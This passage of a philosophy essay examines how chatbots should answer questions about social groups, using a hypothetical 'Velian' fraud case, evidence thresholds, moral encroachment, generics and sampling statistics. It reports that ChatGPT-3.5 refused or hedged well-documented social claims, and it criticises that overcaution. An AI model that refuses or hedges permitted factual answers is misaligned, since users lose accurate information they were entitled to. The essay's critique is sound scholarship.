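*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, another test from 2025, scores models separately on group statistics and on fairness, and derives a conflict between the two. It measures factuality by accuracy, and one of its fairness measures is entropy, which is highest when a model names every group equally often. Suppose four groups have different crime rates and someone asks a model many times which has the highest. If the model names each group a quarter of the time, its entropy is at the maximum of 2 bits, but it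 is right only 25% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. If it is always right, entropy is zero. Above chance, a model has to give up some accuracy to get more entropy, and vice versa.

Factual accuracy and fairness conflict only if we want both from the same answer. The test is designed to avoid this, since answers to objective questions should be factual and answers to subjective ones should be fair. "Which group had the highest conviction rate last year?" has a right answer, and a model that spread its answers evenly across the groups would misinform three users in four. A group statistic can't tell us the answer to "Who do you think stole the purse?", so there we would want the model not to favour any group.

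"Are Velians fraudsters?" could be a request for a rate or for a verdict on Velians' character. It most resembles the correlation questions that Wang and colleagues left out of their tests because those questions don't specify what a good answer would be. For such cases they favour giving the user more than one option, as a translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't mark gender. A chatbot could likewise explain that it can look for a conviction rate, but that a rate wouldn't show what Velians are like.

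### When nobody has counted

In most conversations like the Velian one, no good figure is available. The benefits office may not record which claimants are Velian, or it may not publish what it records. A model that follows the rule of reporting only what people have measured then has nothing to report about the group. The chatbot can describe the five convictions, say that it has found no rate, and name the data that would answer the question.

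The chatbot also can't reassure the user that Velians are no more likely than anyone else to commit fraud. That claim compares two rates, so it needs a count as much as the accusation does. A defender of measured differences would consider the reassurance a guess, though someone who wants to avoid harmful generics might offer it as a kindness. If a later count contradicted it, users would have a reason to distrust the chatbot's other answers about groups.

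The chatbot can't safely replace a missing figure for Velians with one for a wider population, such as all immigrants, because Velians may differ from other immigrants in age, income and how often they claim benefits. It also can't safely rely on what people generally believe about Velians. Jussim's studies found that people's beliefs about groups are often roughly right, but the studies could show this only because someone had counted the real figures. Without such figures for Velians, we can't tell an accurate belief from one that people picked up from newspapers, which may also be where the user's five stories came from.

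Relying on measurement also has a drawback, because officials decide what to count. If a government publishes convictions by nationality but not how often its own staff wrongly accuse claimants, a model that reports every available figure will report a lot about Velian fraud and nothing about wrongful accusations against Velians. The user could get a one-sided impression even if every figure is correct.

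Many of the available figures are weak. Suppose the only source is a survey of 200 Velians in one town, in which three people admitted to benefit fraud. A defender of this view would probably want the chatbot to report the 1.5% along with the survey's size and location. Someone more worried about what a false accusation would do to Velians might want the chatbot to wait for better evidence.

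## The case for demanding more evidence when a claim can harm

Suppose a chatbot reads the survey of 200 Velians and concludes that there is a 70% chance that benefit fraud is more common among Velians than among other adults. Most people would repeat a claim about tomorrow's traffic if they were 70% sure of it. Some philosophers think the claim about Velians needs better evidence, because if it is false, innocent people may lose jobs and homes over it.

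### How the costs of a mistake set the threshold

Call the probability that a claim is true p. Suppose that asserting it brings a benefit b if it is true and a cost c if it is false, and that saying nothing brings neither. The expected benefit of asserting it is pb and the expected cost is (1 − p)c, so a speaker should assert it only if pb is greater than (1 − p)c. Rearranging gives

p > c / (b + c)

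With b = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.9 when c = 9. A probability of 0.7 is therefore enough if a false accusation does as much harm as a true warning does good, but not if it does nine times as much harm.

The formula also explains Leslie's remark that a person who runs from a harmless tiger loses very little. If the benefit of escaping a dangerous tiger is 99 and the harm of a needless sprint is 1, running is sensible whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. A landlord who wrongly avoids Velians also loses little, but the Velians lose a great deal. He will set a low threshold if he counts only his own losses and a high one if he also counts theirs.

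The formula is hard to apply to "Velians are fraudsters", because nobody can give a probability for a sentence without knowing what would make it false. It is easier to apply to "Courts convict Velians of benefit fraud at a higher rate than other adults". Even a true claim can do harm, because people will suspect some Velians who have no conviction. We should subtract that harm from b. If the result is zero or less, no probability is high enough to justify the claim, and the speaker should keep quiet even when certain. This is one way to reach the conclusion of Wodak and colleagues that people ought not to assert harmful generics about social groups, even true ones.

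Nobody has measured b and c for sentences like these. The formula is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for deciding what a chatbot should do.

### From drug safety to the Cosmos Club

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of mistakes. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, reports that several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s recognised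 that scientists could not keep values entirely out of justification.

One objection is that scientists could just report a hypothesis's probability and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.7. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has flaws but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. A chatbot that gives a probability has likewise made a judgement that could be wrong. But a user who hears "70%" at least knows there is room for doubt, and can weigh consequences the chatbot has no information about.

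More recent philosophers have applied a similar idea to beliefs about people. Their thesis, called moral encroachment, is that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. Their standard example comes from *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011). In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was black, as were nearly all of the club's attendants but very few of its members.

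In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu puts numbers on a similar case. A club has 500 guests, of whom 5 are black, and 50 staff, all of whom are black, and everyone is in formal dress. A black man in the lobby is then 91% likely to be staff (50 out of 55). Most people would believe it was going to rain if the forecast said 90%, yet it seems wrong to believe that this man is staff. Basu compares the case to asking a waiter whether a dish contains nuts. If the waiter is "pretty sure" it doesn't, that is good enough for someone who dislikes nuts, but not for someone with a deadly allergy.

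A threshold of 0.95 would rule out the belief about the man in the lobby. But Basu observes that people remain uneasy however high the probability is, and says this is because a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. One example, from *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, is believing, because of someone's race, that he tips badly. On what von Kirchbach (2024), in *A Case against Radical Moral Encroachment*, calls the radical view, a belief is unjustified whenever it wrongs someone. On the moderate view, the wrong raises the amount of evidence needed, and good enough evidence can still justify the belief.

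Von Kirchbach counts Sarah Moss and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger among the moderates. As Basu describes their position, people who reason from statistics about a group to one of its members must keep in mind that that member may be an exception.

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger distinguishes thinking a claim is likely from accepting it, which means taking it for granted and no longer looking for evidence against it. The woman at the club could have thought that Franklin was very probably an attendant and still checked for a uniform. According to Bolinger, a person may accept a claim if the remaining doubt would not change what it is best to do. For example, a guest who wants a drink may assume that Franklin is staff and walk over to him if staff wear nameplates and the guest will notice any mistake before speaking.

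The other way to earn acceptance is through strong evidence, which Bolinger distinguishes from high probability. Suppose a bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong for a court to hold that company liable on this figure alone. But if two companies each owned half the buses, the court could rely on an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time. The threshold formula can't explain this difference, because it would favour the case with the 90% probability.

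### When everyone makes the same mistake

Mistaking a guest for an attendant once is rude but does little lasting damage. Bolinger argues that the harm comes from repetition. Many people take a black man's race as a sign of low status, so the same man repeatedly faces this mistake from unconnected strangers. Together, these mistakes deprive him of chances to be seen as having authority, and he may change how he lives to avoid them. Risks that keep falling on one group are therefore worse than the same risks scattered at random. Someone who knows that others are already making this mistake has a stronger moral reason not to add to it.

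Having millions of users does not by itself raise the threshold of evidence a chatbot should meet. A larger audience increases both the benefit of a true answer, b, and the harm of a false one, c. If both grow a thousandfold, the threshold c/(b + c) stays the same. It rises only if the harm grows faster than the benefit.

With housing, it probably would. Suppose a town has ten landlords, each with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that Velians make bad tenants. If they decide independently, on average one will make the mistake, and a Velian can rent from the other nine. The chance that all ten make it is one in ten billion. Now suppose all ten follow the advice of one chatbot, which has a 10% chance of giving them all the wrong answer. The average number of mistaken landlords is still one, but there is now a 10% chance that no Velian can rent anywhere in town. The tenth refusal does more harm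 than the first because it leaves a family with nowhere to live, while a correct warning helps each landlord about equally.

So Bolinger's argument gets stronger when one model answers everyone, as long as people act on its answers. It also no longer has to assume that people should care about a pattern to which they each add almost nothing. Bolinger supports that assumption with the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to their victims' pain. A model that gives the same false answer a thousand times is more like one torturer who presses all thousand buttons, so its contribution isn't negligible.

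The landlord example exaggerates the difference, since real landlords read the same newspapers and a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question. A developer can also correct a model everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a prejudice, but someone has to notice the error first. Unlike the guest looking for a nameplate, a chatbot usually receives no information about what happened to the people it described.

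### Which arguments apply to claims about groups

Most of these arguments concern inferences from a group to one person, whereas the user in the Velian case wants to infer something about a group from five people. Rudner's argument applies most easily, because he thought every scientific inference was ultimately from a sample to a population. His belt buckle example is therefore already the kind of inference the user is asking about. Bolinger's point about repetition also applies, because a false claim about Velians gives every listener a premise to use against the next Velian they meet.

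The requirement to remember that someone may be an exception does not apply in the same way to claims about groups. A claim that courts convicted 0.3% of Velians already allows for 997 exceptions in every 1,000. The bus case doesn't count against using statistics here either, because a careful count is the best possible evidence about a rate. Basu's claim that beliefs can wrong people is harder to apply. "Velians are fraudsters" plausibly insults every Velian, but it is much less clear that a person who correctly believes the conviction figure wrongs anyone.

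In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) let the estimate of a group's rate itself depend on how bad each kind of error would be. They imagine someone who reads in a newspaper about a study of 500 women working at universities, of whom 150 were faculty and 350 were administrative assistants. The reader then meets Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. Bayesian reasoners start with a prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing the data, and some priors work like imaginary earlier observations. A reader who thinks it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her might start with 300 imaginary faculty members and 100 imaginary assistants. Adding the study gives 450 of each, so this reader thinks Mary is equally likely to be faculty or an assistant. A reader with a weak, even-handed prior would put the chance that she is faculty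 at about 31%.

Babic and Johnson King argue that both readers are rational, because the rules of probability don't determine a prior. More data would bring their estimates closer together. If the study had covered 5,000 women and found the same proportions, the first reader's estimate would fall to 33%.

Letting the consequences of an error affect an estimate is a poor method for a chatbot that serves many people. The reader who wants to be fair to Mary would also estimate that half of such women are faculty, and that number would badly mislead a union official investigating unequal hiring. A false claim about Velians may have very different consequences for a landlord and a charity, but both need the same estimate of how likely the claim is. It is better to leave the consequences out of the estimate and consider them when deciding what to do with it, because using them at both stages would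 count them twice.

### Conflicts between fairness and accuracy

Gendler doubts that people in an unequal society can be both fair and accurate. People lose information if they ignore real differences between racial groups, but learning about those differences gives them associations that they reject and must work to keep in check. Gendler cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which many people accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race, and then treated the same kind of figure as off-limits.

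Babic and Johnson King reply that a fair-minded reader can rationally be slow to draw such conclusions. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) responds more practically that people can arrange their surroundings to keep learned associations from becoming active. For example, a benefits office might hide claimants' surnames from the clerks who check their forms.

The dilemma is less troubling for the Velian question. The five stories don't show how common fraud is, so a chatbot that refuses to generalize from them isn't ignoring a known rate. If it later finds the figures of 0.3% and 0.1%, it can report both without treating the next Velian as a suspect. Fairness and accuracy would conflict only if fairness required the chatbot to hide or deny the figures.

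Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends the opposing view that only evidence and other matters bearing on truth can justify a belief. On this view, the people in the philosophers' examples have usually made an ordinary mistake about the evidence. Franklin was eighty, he was hosting a party, and he wasn't wearing the uniform that every attendant wore. The woman fixed on his race and missed better clues. Basu's version puts everyone in formal dress, which removes one of those clues, but Gardiner would still say that the statistics support only the belief that the man is probably staff. Similarly, if 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we should believe only that it was probably yellow.

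Gardiner also thinks it strange to ask for different amounts of evidence for similar claims, such as "unemployed people smoke more cannabis than employed people" and "wealthy youths smoke more cannabis than poorer ones." A teacher who expected half the class to do better than average but refused to form any view about the other half might be kind, but would be reasoning badly. The problem is even plainer when two sentences make the same claim, as "Velians have a higher conviction rate than other adults" and "other adults have a lower conviction rate than Velians" do. Nobody can need more evidence to believe the first just because it sounds worse.

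Defenders of moral encroachment can answer that evidence alone doesn't tell us how much evidence is enough. Basu cites Michael Pace's argument that no purely epistemic reason, meaning one concerned only with truth and evidence, favors one threshold over another. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks 0.9 is the natural threshold for belief. It is less effective against someone who has no threshold and believes things to the degree that the evidence supports them.

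We don't have to settle this dispute to judge the five news stories. Gardiner counts extrapolating too readily from limited and biased sources among the ordinary mistakes, so ordinary standards already rule out "Velians are fraudsters". A higher threshold would matter when the evidence was fairly good, for example if a survey of several towns suggested a difference but left real doubt about it.

### The cost of saying nothing

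The threshold formula left out the harm that silence can do, and silence often does harm. Puddifoot (2019) describes the worry that people who choose to judge everyone alike may form judgements that don't reflect how traits are distributed, and discusses health professionals as a case. Suppose many Velians work in a quarry and breathe its dust. A doctor who waits for overwhelming evidence before saying that lung disease is more common among Velians will catch it late in some of her patients.

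If staying silent about a true claim does harm s, the threshold becomes c/(b + s + c). With b = 1 and c = 9, it falls from 0.9 when s = 0 to 0.5 when s = 8. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* likewise argues that high moral stakes make belief in some racial generalizations easier to justify.

Claims about dangers to a group often have a low threshold. Suppose someone has been setting fire to Velian shops, and a Velian shopkeeper asks whether her shop is at greater risk than others on the street. A false alarm might lead her to buy a smoke detector and sleep badly for a few nights, but she could die if the chatbot stays silent about a real danger. If b = 1, c = 1 and s = 8, the chatbot should warn her at any probability above 10%. A model that grew more cautious whenever a question mentioned a minority would raise the threshold where it should be low, and might refuse to state even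 well-documented harms. But an insurer could use the same claim to raise premiums for Velian shops, so the potential harm depends on who is asking as well as on the claim itself.

### Believing and asserting

Gardiner objects to a higher threshold for belief. A chatbot could instead judge how likely a claim is from the evidence alone, and use a higher threshold only when deciding whether to assert it. This approach has a precedent in the philosophy of law. Bolinger notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson explained the problem with statistical evidence in court by a rule roughly like "assert a claim only if relying on it would not cost the hearer too much". For the Velian question, the rule would have to count harm to other people too, since the user isn't the one who would lose a home.

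Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, holds that one should not believe what one must not assert, which would make the thresholds for belief and assertion hard to separate. That principle is plausible when the reason for not asserting something is a lack of evidence, but much less plausible when the reason is harm. For example, a doctor must not tell strangers that a patient has cancer, but she should still believe it herself.

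Separating the thresholds also avoids a kind of dishonesty. If the chatbot thinks it 70% likely that fraud is more common among Velians but needs 90% to assert it, it can decline to make the claim, but it should not say the claim is false, which it thinks is only 30% likely. If the user asks how strong the evidence is, the chatbot should answer truthfully, for instance that one small survey suggests the claim is true but a better survey could easily reverse that result.

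Requiring more evidence before the chatbot asserts a claim about Velians protects them only from what it tells people. Suppose a letting agency uses the same model to rank applicants for a flat. The model could rank every Velian last because of its 70% estimate, without asserting anything about Velians. The harm a mistake could do would then also have to limit how the model uses the estimate.

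## The case for generics that state their scope and social cause

A higher threshold can stop a chatbot from falsely accusing Velians, but also from reporting how other people treat them. Suppose rental agents reject Velians far more often than other applicants. If a user asks whether Velians find it hard to rent, the natural answer is the generic "Velians find it hard to rent". On the fourth view, a model may use such a sentence if it also says whom the claim covers and what social conditions sustain the pattern.

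A chatbot might say that Velians who arrived in the past ten years work in low-paid jobs because licensing boards do not recognise Velian diplomas. Limiting the claim to recent arrivals leaves out Velians who went to school in the country. The boards could remove the stated cause by changing their rules, so listeners have less reason to conclude that Velians are naturally suited to low-paid work. Anyone who doubts the claim also knows what to look up, which they wouldn't if the chatbot had said only "Velians work in low-paid jobs".

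### How ChatGPT-3.5 handled social generics

Zhu defends this view in *How Should AI Talk about Us?*, partly because ChatGPT-3.5 was so inconsistent in hedging on social generics and refusing them. For example, if a user asks whether Velians work in hotels, a model might hedge by saying that some do but that people should avoid stereotypes, or refuse by saying that it can't generalize about a community.

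ChatGPT-3.5 sometimes hedged or refused to answer even when a claim was not doubtful. In the abstract of the UC Irvine talk *How should AI talk about us?*, Zhu gives the sample prompt "Do immigrants hold lower-paying jobs?" and reports that the model's answers to such prompts were sometimes over-censored or played down structural inequality.

A user can learn something from a hedge only if the model hedges weak claims more often than strong ones. If it hedges eight in ten well-documented claims and eight in ten rumours, a user who sees a hedge knows no more about the claim than before. If it hedged only two in ten well-documented claims but still eight in ten rumours, a rumour would be four times as likely to be hedged, and the user would have a reason to be careful when they saw a hedge.

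Some hedging would have been justified in one of Zhu's examples. Zhu treats "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night" as well documented, but the sentence doesn't say what it compares women with. Suppose 100,000 men each take 50 night walks alone in a year and strangers attack 100 of them, while 100,000 women each take 10 such walks and strangers attack 40 of them. Per person, men are 2.5 times as likely to be attacked. Per walk, women are twice as likely, with 4 attacks per 100,000 walks versus 2 for men. A woman deciding whether to walk home needs the per-walk comparison, but a reply that only warned her against stereotypes would omit both.

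Zhu did not analyse a dataset, so this case study of an old model shows that the inconsistency occurred but not how common it was. Newer models may have the opposite fault. In *Generics in science communication*, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generic scientific conclusions as applying more widely than laypeople did.

### When individual differences are beside the point

Chatbots often remind users that every individual is different. This reminder, an individuation hedge, is a sensible part of a reply to "Are Velians fraudsters?", because that question invites the user to attribute the same character to 50,000 people. It is a poor reply to "Do letting agents discriminate against Velians?"

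Suppose agents refuse 40% of Velian applicants and 20% of other applicants. Knowing that one Velian applicant is a surgeon and another is a student doesn't tell us whether agents treat a Velian surname as a reason to refuse. Researchers can test this by sending agents pairs of invented applications that list the same income, job and references and differ only in surname. If agents still refuse applications with Velian surnames more often, differences in the applicants' circumstances can't explain it.

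The reminder can also sound like a "no". After six agents turn her down, a Velian woman may ask a chatbot whether this happens to other Velians. If it replies that every applicant is different, she could reasonably take that to mean the refusals were about her personally.

### Generics in social criticism

Saul lists sentences that social justice campaigners might want to use, such as "Black people face discrimination", "Women are expected to want children" and "Muslims are profiled by airport security". A rule against social generics would exclude all of these, along with some good things to tell children, such as "Girls play football", or that Muslims are celebrating Eid, so they should wish a Muslim friend a happy Eid.

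The sentences for campaigners all describe how other people treat a group, so the verb already points to a social cause. "Immigrants work low-wage jobs" describes what the members themselves do, so a listener has to supply a reason and may assume laziness or lack of talent. Stating the cause therefore matters much more for Zhu's example than for Saul's.

Ritchie (2019), in *Should We Use Racial and Gender Generics?*, argues that generics are our best means of describing structural violence and discrimination, because many of them are true only if a pattern is systematic. Campaigners could often use a figure instead, and "agents refuse 40% of Velian applicants and 20% of others" is a fairly damning criticism, but a figure can be true by accident. Suppose ten Velians applied for flats last month and agents refused four. If agents refuse every kind of applicant 20% of the time, they will still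 refuse four or more out of ten about 12% of the time. Such a coincidence would not make "Velians face discrimination" true, because that requires something lasting in the way agents work to produce the refusals.

Ritchie's argument also gives a chatbot a reason for caution. If a generic conveys more than a figure, the chatbot needs more evidence for it. "Velians commit benefit fraud", for example, would suggest a systematic pattern when the user's only evidence is five convictions.

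Ritchie says another advantage of generics is that they can remain true despite counterexamples. One Velian with a pleasant flat doesn't refute "Velians face discrimination". Saul is less optimistic, and says that in practice people can too easily deny a true generic by citing a single exception. She mentions people who reason that they can't be racist because racists dislike black people and they have a black friend. They treat a claim about black people in general as a claim about every black person.

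Ritchie and Saul can both be right, since Ritchie is discussing what would make a generic false and Saul is discussing what persuades people. A user who reads that Velians face discrimination may well reply that his Velian neighbour found a flat in a week. The chatbot will have a better answer if it has also said that agents refuse 40% of Velian applicants, because that means they accept 60%, so plenty of Velians should have flats.

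Saul also finds a tension in Leslie's case against generics. Leslie writes that many English explorers reported on Africa without broad generalizations, yet readers formed stereotypes from the incidents alone. If so, Saul argues, people will keep generalizing from incidents whether or not anyone uses a generic. The Velian user has already read five stories, and a chatbot that only avoids generic sentences doesn't change whatever conclusion the user has drawn from them.

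Saul would rather press people for their evidence. For example, she would ask someone who says "Muslims are terrorists" how many terrorists he knows of among more than a billion Muslims, and whether he has any evidence that being Muslim makes a person more likely to be one. She would ask similar questions if he said "many" or "most". A chatbot could ask these questions about its own claims before making them, including claims sympathetic to a group.

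This argument shows that avoiding generics has a downside, but it doesn't show that the useful ones are harmless. Rhodes, Leslie and the psychologist Susan Gelman (2025) argue that children take generics as a sign of objective and natural differences between people, and that generics sometimes have the same effects regardless of their content. In that case, "Girls play football" might correct one stereotype while strengthening a child's belief that girls and boys differ by nature. Saul doubts the evidence shows that generics are especially to blame for this, but she accepts that if they did have this effect, we shouldn't use them at all.

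### Four simpler rules

Zhu considers four simpler rules for chatbots and finds significant drawbacks in each. A complete ban on social generics would exclude Saul's useful sentences as well as the insults. The other rules are meant to keep more of the useful sentences, but have mixed success.

If a chatbot used generics only when it had strong data, it wouldn't call Velians fraudsters on the basis of five stories. But data are often scarcest about the people with the least power. Courts keep careful records of everyone they convict, while letting agents have no reason to record the origin of everyone they refuse, so the chatbot might be free to generalize about Velian convictions but not about the refusals. Strong data on a rate also don't establish its cause. Even if court records proved that Velians have the higher conviction rate, saying "Velians commit benefit fraud" would still mislead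 people, especially if a confusing form explained the gap.

Another rule would forbid generics about vulnerable groups. It would protect Velians from an accusation, but it would also keep the chatbot from warning them about danger or explaining why they can't find flats. Developers would have to decide which groups are vulnerable, and the answer can change from one town to the next. The chatbot could also get around the rule by accident, just by rewording a sentence. The rule would forbid "Velians face discrimination from letting agents" but allow the same claim phrased as a generic about letting agents, "letting agents discriminate against Velians."

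The easiest option for a developer is a standard disclaimer: the chatbot would generalize as before and add "of course, not all Velians are like this". But someone who thinks Velians are fraudsters already allows for exceptions, so the disclaimer doesn't contradict his belief. It also doesn't help readers tell a rumour from a pattern that researchers have documented for decades, because it can follow either one. If the chatbot also adds it to harmless generalizations like "nurses take pulses", readers will probably stop reading it.

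### The proposed dialogue

Zhu calls the alternative an "Interdisciplinary Expert-Driven Counterfactual Dialogue" and offers three strategies for implementing it. Developers would bring expert knowledge into training. The chatbot would have a clarifying dialogue with the user. The conversation would also include prompts to consider how a pattern would change under other conditions.

Experts can't take part in every conversation, so they can help a lot during training. A sociologist who has studied why Velians work in hotels could correct sample answers, and the model could learn from the corrections. But an economist might attribute Velians' wages to a lack of experience, and the sociologist might attribute them to the licensing boards. The developer would have to choose which explanation the model learns or teach it that the experts disagree. If the developer chose badly, the model would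 repeat one side's theory to everyone who asked.

The dialogue is meant to find out what the user wants to know. Someone who asks whether immigrants hold lower-paying jobs may be a student writing about wages, an immigrant looking for work or someone arguing about welfare. The chatbot could ask which country the user means and whether the question is about recent arrivals or all immigrants. But some users won't reply, and a model summarizing ten thousand survey responses overnight has nobody to ask. In those cases, the model has to choose a scope itself and state it in the answer.

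The remaining strategy uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were different. For the Velians, a good question is what would happen to convictions if the benefits office translated its income form. To answer it, a person has to consider the form as a possible cause instead of simply assuming that Velians are dishonest.

This is a structural explanation. Neufeld and colleagues point out that such explanations can support stable generalizations, just as explanations from a group's inner nature can. For example, Velians could work in low-paid jobs for decades if the licensing boards never changed their rules. People seem capable of thinking this way. *Structural thinking about social categories*, by Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, documents such reasoning in three studies with 281 participants. Experimental results are mixed, however, on how far stating a social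 cause weakens essentialism about real groups.

*Structural Thinking and Epistemic Injustice* (Ayala-Lopez and Vasilyeva, 2019) connects structural thinking to epistemic injustice, the wronging of people as sources of knowledge, for example by believing them less because of their group. Suppose a Velian tells a benefits clerk that the income form is confusing. A clerk who thinks Velians are dishonest by nature will probably take this as an excuse, while one who has considered the form as a cause may take it as a useful report of bad design.

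### Evidence for a social cause

A stated social cause is a further claim, and it can be false even when the pattern is real. Discrimination is the obvious explanation for agents who refuse 40% of Velian applicants and 20% of others. But suppose agents refuse 60% of people with low incomes and 10% of everyone else, whatever their origin. If 60% of Velian applicants and 20% of other applicants have low incomes, the refusal rates will be

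Velians: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

Others: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

The whole gap then comes from income. A chatbot that blamed it on hostility to Velian surnames would be wrong, and might lead a charity to spend its money on complaints against agents when it could do more by getting Velian diplomas recognised. The pairs of matched applications would help test this, because agents should treat the two surnames alike if income explains the gap.

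Answering counterfactual questions also takes data. Courts convicted 150 of the 50,000 Velian adults, a rate of 0.3%. If 100 of those cases came from honest mistakes on the income form, a translated form could bring the rate down to 0.1%, the same as for other adults. If only 10 did, the rate would still be 0.28%. A chatbot can ask how much a translated form would lower the rate, but it can't answer without seeing the case files.

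"Social cause" is also a broad label. *Explaining Injustice* (Ayala-López and Beeghly) contrasts structural accounts with individualistic ones, which explain injustice by people's preferences, beliefs and choices. Clerks who dislike Velians and a form that Velians can't read are both social causes of wrongful convictions, but retraining the clerks won't fix the form. A chatbot that attributes the convictions to "social factors" doesn't tell the user which of these causes is responsible. Structural accounts can be hard to spell out, too. Ayala-López (2018) defends one in *A structural explanation of injustice in conversations* but admits that such explanations are unintuitive and that their mechanism is unclear.

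A model could give a social cause as readily as a prejudiced person assumes an essence. If developers reward it for attaching a cause to every claim about a group, it will learn to produce plausible ones. Poverty, discrimination and language barriers fit almost any immigrant community and almost any bad outcome, so users would struggle to tell a tested explanation from a guess. A sympathetic guess can also do harm. A landlord who reads that Velians commit fraud because they are poor may stop thinking they are dishonest by nature but still refuse to rent to them.

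In the Velian conversation, offering a cause, even a kind-sounding one, would be a mistake. "Velians commit benefit fraud because the form confuses them" assumes there is a pattern to explain, and five news stories don't show one. A user who began by asking whether Velians are fraudsters would come away believing that they are, but that they have an excuse. Requiring a generic to state its social cause is therefore useful only once there is good evidence for the generic itself.

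Sometimes there is good evidence for a pattern but not for any cause. If Zhu's condition is strict, a chatbot can't use a generic in such cases, much as Emerick and Hildebrand would forbid anyone to project a pattern they can't explain. Suppose lung disease is three times as common among Velians in the quarry towns as among their neighbours, and nobody knows whether the reason is dust, damp housing or smoking. The chatbot could tell their doctors that lung disease is more common among Velians in those towns, that researchers haven't established why, and that quarry dust is a possible cause. The chatbot wouldn't have been wrong even if a later study found that the cause was damp housing.

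## What a few cases can show about a group

To find out whether there is a pattern of Velian fraud to explain, we would need to know how many people in each group committed benefit fraud, including those never convicted. Suppose an auditor with access to every file finds that 1% of all adults committed benefit fraud last year, and that 10% of these offenders were Velian, although Velians make up only 5% of adults.

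### From a share of offenders to a rate

In a country of 1,000,000 adults, 1% is 10,000 offenders. Of these, 1,000 are Velian and 9,000 are not, so the rates are

Velians: 1,000 / 50,000 = 2%

Others: 9,000 / 950,000 ≈ 0.95%

Velians offend at about 2.1 times the rate of other adults, and 98% of them, or 49,000 people, don't offend at all. Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability that an offender is Velian into the probability that a Velian is an offender, gives the same result:

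P(fraud | Velian) = P(Velian | fraud) × P(fraud) / P(Velian) = 0.10 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.02

A newspaper reporting the auditor's findings would probably print that one in ten benefit cheats is Velian. That is true, but readers who reverse it and conclude that one in ten Velians cheats will think there are 5,000 Velian offenders instead of 1,000. The headline also doesn't show whether Velians are more likely to offend than other people, because that depends on how many Velians there are. In every row of this table, 1% of adults offend and 10% of the offenders are Velian.

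| Velian share of all adults | Rate among Velians | Rate among others |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The headline also leaves out how common fraud is. If only 0.1% of all adults had committed fraud, Velians would still have done so at about twice the rate of others, but 99.8% of Velians would be innocent.

The conviction rates of 0.3% for Velians and 0.1% for everyone else amount to 150 Velians and 950 other people. If all of them were guilty, they make up 15% of the Velian offenders and just under 11% of the rest. Velians could therefore have three times the conviction rate of their neighbours while offending only about twice as often, because investigators caught a larger share of the Velian offenders.

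### Five stories chosen for their outcome

The chatbot has five stories and no auditor, and the stories are consistent with very different rates. For example, if courts convict 15% of Velian offenders and newspapers report one in five of those convictions, only about 3% of offenders appear in the news.

| Share of Velians who commit fraud in a year | Offenders | Convictions | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
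| 0.5% | 250 | about 38 | about 8 |
| 1% | 500 | 75 | 15 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 150 | 30 |

A user who wants five stories can find them in every row. If 1% of all adults offend, Velians in the top row offend about half as often as their neighbours, and those in the bottom row about twice as often. The user could give the chatbot the same five stories in either case.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. If the user kept searching until they found five convicted Velians, the chance of ending with five is close to 1 at all three rates, so the stories give us no reason to prefer any of them. If the user had instead drawn five names at random from a register of Velian adults, the probability that all five were offenders would be 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 300 million, if 2% of Velians offend, and 1,024 times smaller if 0.5% do. Such a draw would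 favour 2% over 0.5% by about a thousand to one, but it would also suggest that all three rates were much too low.

How the user searched can reverse what the stories suggest. If the user had gone through every newspaper for a year and found only five stories, that would count against the 2% rate, because at that rate we would expect about 30.

*Beware of samples!* lists selective-outcome sampling among the ways sampling distorts judgement. The paper argues that people cannot understand and control for how their samples arose, so bias in the sample becomes bias in the judgement.

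### What a random sample adds

Random samples avoid this problem, but small ones say surprisingly little. Suppose a researcher draws 20 names at random from the register of Velian adults and finds that three of these people work in hotels. The share in the sample is 15%. To find the range of population rates that fit this result reasonably well, statisticians can use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

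Here p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95 samples in 100. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so hotels might employ one Velian in 20 or more than a third of them. If the researcher asked 200 people and 30 worked in hotels, the interval would narrow to between 11% and 21%.

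None of this shows whether Velians are more likely than other people to work in hotels. For that, the researcher needs a second sample, of non-Velians. Suppose she draws 20 and finds one hotel worker, compared with three among the 20 Velians. A difference this large could easily arise by chance. If being Velian made no difference, three or more of the four hotel workers would still be in the Velian sample about 30% of the time.

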